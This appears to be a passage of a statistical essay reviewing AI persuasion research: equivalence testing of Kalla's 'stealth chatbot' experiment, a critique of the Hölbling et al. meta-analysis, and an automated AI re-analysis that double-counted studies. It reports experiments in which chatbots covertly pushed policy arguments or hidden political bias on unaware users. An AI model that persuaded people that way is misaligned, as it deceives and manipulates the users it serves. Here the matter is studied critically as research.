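The Reddit researchers ranked AI against users' success rates from the year before the experiment. They justified using the older data by noting that the overall human rate that year did not differ significantly from the rate during the experiment (p = 0.10). This treats a non-significant difference as no difference, although the two periods may have differed.

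To show that an effect is negligible, researchers can use an equivalence test. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests:

1. Before seeing the data, choose the smallest effect of interest, for example 0.10 SD.
2. Test whether the data rule out a true effect of +0.10 SD or more.
3. Test whether they rule out a true effect of −0.10 SD or less.
4. If both tests are significant at the 5 per cent level, conclude that the effect is smaller than 0.10 SD in either direction.

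This gives the same answer as checking whether the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely between −0.10 and +0.10. The interval is 90 per cent rather than 95 because each of the two one-sided tests has a 5 per cent error rate.

Applying the test to the stealth chatbot requires assuming a standard error. If the arms were equal in size, each had about 1,053 people. If people's first answers predicted half the variation in their final ones, the standard error was √(2 × 0.5 / 1,053), or about 0.031 SD. The estimate of 0.034 would then be 2.1 standard errors below +0.10 (p = 0.016) and 4.3 above −0.10 (p < 0.001), so it would pass both tests. With a smallest effect of interest of 0.05 SD, the estimate would be half a standard error below the upper limit (p = 0.30), so it would fail.

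| Assumption | Standard error | 90% interval | Below 0.10 SD? | Below 0.05 SD? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers predict half the variation | 0.031 | −0.017 to 0.085 | Yes | No |
| The same, but a third of people drop out | 0.038 | −0.028 to 0.096 | Yes, barely | No |
| First answers predict nothing | 0.044 | −0.038 to 0.106 | No | No |

The experiment could therefore probably rule out an effect of 0.10 SD but not one of 0.05 SD. If the true effect were 0.034 SD, a team would need about 33,000 people per arm for a 90 per cent chance of showing that it was below 0.05 SD.

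Whether 0.05 SD matters depends on the comparison. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, from the American think tank AEI, describes a study in which a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points on a 100-point scale. That was about four times the average effect of political advertisements in earlier elections, which was therefore about 1 point. If ratings had a standard deviation of 25, 1 point would be 0.04 SD, slightly more than the stealth chatbot's estimated effect. Campaigns spend heavily on effects of that size. "Little effect" accurately describes Kalla's estimate compared with the open conversation, but a regulator worried about advertisements might not call it negligible.

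An effect can also be statistically significant but negligible. In the 77,000-response study, the interval for personalisation excluded zero but lay entirely below 1 percentage point, so the effect would be negligible if the smallest effect that mattered were 1 point.

*Just the facts*, the comparison of eight versions of the conspiracy-debunking chatbot, supports its null results in another way. A version that offered facts without any instruction to persuade did about as well as the standard one. The difference was 0.55 points, with a 95 per cent Bayesian interval from −3.73 to 4.88. The Bayes factor was about 9, meaning the data were about nine times as probable if the versions were equally effective as under the researchers' model of a difference. But the interval still includes a gap of nearly 5 points, which would be a large part of the average effect of 11.6.

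### How often did the subject come up?

Kalla's stealth chatbot argued only when the policy came up naturally, so its average effect presumably includes people who never mentioned the policy. That average is the right number for predicting what would happen if a company secretly modified its chatbot this way, but it is a much poorer measure of how persuasive the hidden arguments were when people encountered them.

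If the policy came up for everyone, the hidden arguments shifted each person by an average of 0.034 SD. If it came up for one person in ten, and the chatbot had no effect on the others, the average shift among those who heard the arguments was 0.34 SD, almost as large as in the open conversation. The overall average would then be low because few people heard the arguments, rather than because people resisted them. The AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* found that about one in eight British voters had used chatbots to get answers around the last general election. At that rate of exposure, and on the same assumption, the effect would be 0.27 SD among those who heard the arguments.

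An earlier experiment also suggests that exposure matters. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), participants formed opinions on unfamiliar political topics and divided a budget between four areas of government. They discussed these decisions with a liberal, conservative or neutral model, without knowing its leaning. Both Democrats and Republicans leaned towards their chatbot's bias, according to the University of Washington's *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people’s political views*. Hidden bias can therefore influence people who have to discuss a topic with a chatbot, at least when they know little about it.

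Measurement timing may also have widened the gap Kalla found between the open conversation and the stealth arguments. If participants answered straight after the open conversation, its effect had no time to fade, whereas they had seen some of the stealth arguments weeks earlier. If the open conversation's effect faded as fast as GPT-4o's did when Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted people in the UK, it would fall from 0.36 SD to about 0.14 after a month. At the rate found in the later study of expert persuaders, it would fall to about 0.05 after three and a half months. A follow-up survey of all three arms would measure how much of the gap lasts.

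### Do survey experiments overstate the risk?

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots cannot force people into openly persuasive conversations. Others had already made similar arguments. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that people in experiments, unlike voters, have agreed to give a chatbot their attention.

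Tadepalli's best evidence comes from a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7 per cent replied, or 17 in every 1,000. Even if all 17 conversations had the same 21-percentage-point effect as Kalla's open one, the campaign would change the answers of only three or four of the 1,000 voters texted.

Tadepalli also notes that Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of spending on AI-generated advertisements, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is much weaker evidence because polls can be wrong for many reasons, nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements, and advertisements are different from conversations.

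The claim about attention seems right to me for campaigns that must find their own audience, but the eight-week experiment tested only one policy and one way of raising it. A chatbot that brought up politics unprompted would reach more people, although it might also annoy them or reveal that it was trying to persuade them. People may be easier to persuade on an unfamiliar local issue than on an economic policy they already have a view on. Eight weeks is also short compared with the years someone might use the same assistant.

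Newer models may be more persuasive too. Linch argues that published studies lag behind the latest systems and often fail to draw out their full ability. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found no consistent evidence, in an experiment with 5,267 people, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more persuasive than a short campaign video. Chen and colleagues later found that other models were clearly more persuasive than such a video on immigration. But a more persuasive model doesn't solve the problem of getting people's attention. If the chatbot in Tadepalli's example were twice as persuasive, the campaign would change about seven answers in 1,000 instead of three or four.

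The result of Kalla's open conversation is consistent with the many survey experiments in which chatbots changed people's views, so that finding has replicated. The stealth chatbot's small effect suggests that the finding does not generalise to eight weeks of ordinary use. More such survey experiments, however large, would not have revealed this, because they are all designed to hold people's attention.

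Users of r/ChangeMyView ask strangers to argue with them, so even a perfectly randomised Reddit experiment would have measured persuasion only among people who had invited it. To learn whether attention explains the difference, researchers could randomly vary how often a chatbot brings up a policy, from never to once a week. Participants would agree in advance to use an assistant that may try to influence them. The researchers would need to record every exposure and survey everyone again months later, including those who had stopped using the chatbot.

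## What a meta-analysis of seven studies can and cannot show

When experiments disagree as much as the two field studies do, researchers can average their results in a meta-analysis. They collect the studies on a question, convert the results to a common scale and give more weight to the more precise ones. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 estimates from 7 studies with 17,422 participants to test whether language models are more persuasive than people. It found almost no difference on average. That average is easy to misread because the studies compared different things and most of the models are now very old.

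### From 112 papers to seven

Hölbling and colleagues searched five databases up to 22 May 2025 and found 112 papers after removing duplicates. They rejected 63 on the title and abstract and read the other 49 in full. Of these, 38 had unsuitable methods, such as no valid comparison between AI and human messages. Four more did not report the statistics needed to calculate an effect. Hölbling and colleagues wrote to the researchers behind those four papers, but none supplied enough information.

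| What the study compared | Model | Format | Domain in the review | Estimates | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and paid persuaders, on quiz answers | Claude 3.5 | Conversation | Other | 1 | 708 |
| Political chatbots and videos | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 | Conversation | Politics | 2 | 8,411 |
| AI and human debaters | GPT-4 | Conversation | Politics | 2 | 600 |
| Health stories | GPT-4 | Message | Health | 2 | 734 |
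| Propaganda articles | GPT-3 | Message | Other | 1 | 4,116 |
| Pro-vaccination messages | GPT-3 | Message | Health | 2 | 1,245 |
| Messages about policies | GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | Message | Politics | 2 | 1,608 |

The "human persuaders" varied as much as the models. Nearly half the participants came from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, which used recordings for the human side. In its first experiment, people watched a teacher speak for three minutes, and in its second, they watched a campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds. Neither experiment can show how a chatbot compares with a person who can reply.

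The seven studies do not include *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, the published version of the experiment with 25,982 Americans. That experiment had AI, human and control groups, and more participants than those seven combined. The search terms or the eligibility rules may have excluded it. Hölbling and colleagues call their rules deliberately strict, but they mention no registered protocol, so readers cannot check which rules they set before seeing the results.

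### One average, many true effects

Hedges' g is a standardised difference with a correction for small samples, which slightly exaggerate such differences. The correction multiplies the difference by 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the number of people, and with 300 people it lowers the result by only a quarter of 1 per cent. A positive g here means that AI was more persuasive than humans.

The simplest average would assume that all the studies estimate the same true effect. Hölbling and colleagues used a random-effects model, which assumes that each estimate has its own true effect and that these vary around an average. The weight of each estimate is

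weight = 1 / (v + τ²)

where v is the estimate's chance variance and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects. The published figures imply a τ of about 0.10. The experiment with 4,511 people therefore counts only about twice as much as a comparison with 300, because a larger sample reduces v but not τ.

The pooled g was 0.02, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09 (p = 0.53). I², the share of the variation between estimates that reflects real differences rather than chance, was 76 per cent. I² does not measure the size of those differences. If every study had recruited more people, chance would have contributed less and I² would have been higher, even with the same true effects.

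The size of τ is more informative. If it is 0.10, the true effect in another study of this kind would probably lie between about −0.2 and 0.25. On a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 25, that range runs from a 5 pp lead for humans to a 6 pp lead for AI. The 5.9 pp lead over professional canvassers that Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 is just inside this range, so it does not contradict the meta-analysis. The confidence interval is much narrower because it describes only the average effect.

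### Looking for missing studies

If researchers publish small studies only when AI wins, the small studies in a meta-analysis will show a larger advantage for AI than the large ones do. Egger's test checks for this pattern by fitting a line to the estimates and their standard errors and testing whether it slopes, which it did here (p = 0.018). Trim-and-fill removes the most extreme estimates on one side until the rest look symmetrical, then puts them back with mirror images to stand in for missing studies. In this case it added no studies, and Hölbling and colleagues concluded that the risk of publication bias was low.

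Twelve estimates are too few to support that conclusion. Egger's test detects asymmetry whatever its cause, and a single unusual study can produce it. Hölbling and colleagues, in the appendix to their preprint, trace the asymmetry mainly to one small study with a large effect, Salvi and colleagues' debates in which GPT-4 had personal information. Those debates also differed from the other studies in design, so the asymmetry may reflect a real difference between studies rather than hidden results.

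Trim-and-fill uses the ranks of the estimates, so an outlier counts only as the most extreme of the twelve, however far it is from the rest. This may be why the two tests disagree. The review also dropped four studies for lack of statistics, and trim-and-fill would detect that gap only if the missing results leaned clearly in one direction. It is also unclear which results researchers would withhold, since a finding that AI matches humans is nearly as newsworthy as a finding that AI beats them.

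The same disagreement appears in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating meta-analysis of how well people work with AI. Egger's test showed clear asymmetry for one of its two outcomes (p < 0.001), while trim-and-fill again added no estimates. *AutoAnalysis* used a version of Egger's test that allows for related estimates. Hölbling and colleagues treated all 12 of their estimates as independent, although both debate estimates came from a single experiment.

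*LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a regularly updated meta-analysis of AI in mathematics teaching, instead averages over several statistical models, some that assume publication bias and some that don't, and puts the probability of bias at 27 per cent. This is more useful than a verdict of "low risk" because readers can see that the data have not settled whether publication bias is present.

### Six coefficients for seven studies

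Hölbling and colleagues also tested whether the model, the format or the domain explained the differences between results. None was significant alone (p = 0.60, 0.53 and 0.34). When they put all three into one analysis, every coefficient was significant, and the factors together "explained" 82 per cent of the variation in true effects. They write in the abstract that this suggests the three are "important contextual factors", but they also warn in the paper that the analysis may be overfitted.

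Overfitting happens when an analysis has so many adjustable numbers that it can match the quirks of its data. This one has six: a starting value, one coefficient for format, two for model and two for domain. There are 12 estimates, but each of the seven studies in the table has its own combination of model, format and domain, so the analysis is using six numbers to match seven study averages. In an ordinary regression on seven averages, five characteristics invented at random would on average explain 83 per cent of the variation. The review calculated its 82 per cent differently, so the two figures are close by coincidence, but its analysis has the same overfitting problem.

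Almost all the remaining evidence about the fit comes from pairs of estimates within the same study. They tend to agree because they share a research team, materials and a way of measuring persuasion. Giving each study nearly its own average will therefore reduce the unexplained variation whether or not model, format and domain matter. Arbitrary labels that separated the studies equally well could also have reduced it.

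The individual coefficients are just as fragile. One indicates that GPT-3 did better against humans than GPT-4 did, by 0.22 standard deviations (p = 0.03). Arithmetically, this coefficient compares just two studies, one on pro-vaccination messages and one on health stories. People in the vaccination study rated how effective the messages seemed, while people in the health-story study gave their own policy views or intentions. The difference could come from the questions, the topics or the human writers, and there is no way to tell which.

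An earlier version of the review, *The Persuasive Power of LLMs*, included eight studies and 20,184 participants. Its average effect was almost the same (g = 0.01), but the I² remaining after adjustment for the three factors was 14 per cent, compared with 36 per cent in the published version.

The 25,982-person experiment is a better way to study such differences. The researchers randomly assigned people to messages from 24 models, then ran a preregistered meta-analysis of the 24 results with model size as the main explanatory variable. The models still differed in ways other than size, but the participant pool, issues and questions were the same for all of them.

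### An average of old models

About 40 per cent of the participants in Hölbling and colleagues' meta-analysis were in comparisons of human texts with texts by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Two of these comparisons come from experiments that Bai, Voelkel and colleagues ran in late 2022 and reported in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025). On a 101-point scale, the AI messages did 0.26 points better than messages by untrained writers in one experiment and 0.52 points worse in the other. Both confidence intervals rule out differences much larger than 2 points. These results are good evidence that the models of 2022 roughly matched untrained writers, but they reveal almost nothing about the models of 2026.

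Such a result can quickly become outdated, as the political chatbots show. In *A Framework*, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 did no better than the videos. When Chen and colleagues, whose team overlapped with the earlier one, tested newer models in August 2025, the chatbots beat a campaign video on immigration. They also shifted views on the minimum wage by 13.6 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a video. The minimum-wage comparison is weaker because a technical fault left the video blank, so the team used the video's effect from the earlier study, adjusted for differences between the samples. The newer chatbots also wrote more, typically 614 words instead of 281, so better models may not fully explain the change.

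A pooled average changes slowly because the old studies stay in it. If a large new experiment found a g of 0.30, adding it to the 12 estimates would raise the average only from 0.02 to about 0.05. When Hölbling and colleagues added the studies in chronological order, the average rose from below zero to about zero. They caution that later studies also used more conversation and personalisation.

Pooling more studies does not solve this problem. Huang and Wang, in *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, combined 121 experiments covering 53,977 people and also found AI about as persuasive as humans overall. But their AI "agents" included virtual assistants, robot journalists and AI doctors, so the average doesn't describe any particular technology. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises their results as showing that AI changed behaviour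 more than humans did in one-way communication but not in two-way communication. Hölbling and colleagues' combined analysis suggested the opposite, that AI does relatively better in conversation.

### The automated re-analysis

*AUTOSYNTHESIS* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) used a team of AI agents to repeat the review in July 2026. Two of its authors had also worked on the original review. The agents searched for papers, extracted the statistics and pooled them in about half an hour, for about $1.50. They found 19 eligible papers but could use only eight, which gave 20 estimates.

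| | Original review | Automated review |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled g | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.05 to 0.09 | 0.06 to 0.23 |
| I² | 76% | 88% |
| Egger's test | p = 0.018 | p = 0.006 |

Taherinezhad and colleagues describe the two results as broadly similar because they differ by less than 0.20, a tolerance that other researchers had used for re-analyses. But one review found no significant difference and the other found that AI was more persuasive. With a standard deviation of 25, 0.20 is 5 percentage points, nearly as large as AI's lead over the canvassers.

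The higher average does not show that models have improved. Despite its later search date, the automated review included no model newer than DeepSeek v3, and 13 of its 20 estimates came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Its research question also covered comparisons with any "non-LLM or human-authored control messages". AI is nearly always more persuasive than a neutral text, so combining comparisons against neutral texts with those against human persuaders raises the average.

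The list of estimates mistakenly includes Bai and colleagues' three experiments twice, once from the published article and once from a preprint with a different title. The system identified duplicates by title, so it missed this one and counted eight studies instead of seven. Another preprint had a third title, *Artificial intelligence can persuade humans on political issues*. One of the double-counted experiments had no human-written messages, so it could only compare AI with a neutral text.

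The reviews also seem to differ on the quiz experiment in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. The automated review's two estimates for Claude 3.5 both come from that experiment and average 0.39 in favour of AI. The coefficients in Hölbling and colleagues' combined analysis add up to −0.07 for the same experiment. Either that analysis fits the experiment badly or the two reviews recorded very different results. Hölbling and colleagues posted their data and code, so anyone can check.

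### What would make pooling work

None of the seven studies reported a standardised effect, so Hölbling and colleagues had to calculate each one from other figures. This leaves room for error even when those figures are correct. Suppose a chatbot beats a human by 5 percentage points, and the standard deviation is 25 for final ratings and 18 for changes in rating. The same result then gives a g of 0.20 or 0.28, depending on which standard deviation the reviewer finds in the paper.

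To let others pool their results, researchers should report:

- the number of people, average and standard deviation in each group, before and after the treatment, and how strongly the two ratings correlate
- who or what the AI competed against, including the humans' training, pay and time limits
- the model snapshot, the instructions and the dates of the experiment
- which outcome is the main one
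- any participants or control groups shared with other papers, and the titles of earlier versions.

Open data would cover most of this list and let reviewers run the same analysis on every study. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) does this for its own two experiments on warnings. The researchers fitted the same regression in each and expressed every effect as a percentage reduction in persuasion before pooling them.

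Several laboratories could agree on a protocol before any of them collects data, an approach known as a prospective meta-analysis. They would use the same models, questions and human comparison, and commit to including every result, so that no study could be left out because of its findings. They could also randomise the model and format within each experiment, instead of inferring the effects of each from differences between studies.

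Adding laboratories would improve precision more than enlarging each laboratory's sample. If τ were still 0.10, ten laboratories with 1,000 people each would estimate the average g with a standard error of about 0.037. Doubling each sample would reduce this only to 0.035, whereas doubling the number of laboratories would reduce it to 0.026. A shared protocol would probably also lower τ, because some of the present variation must come from comparing chatbots with videos in one study and with paid persuaders in another.
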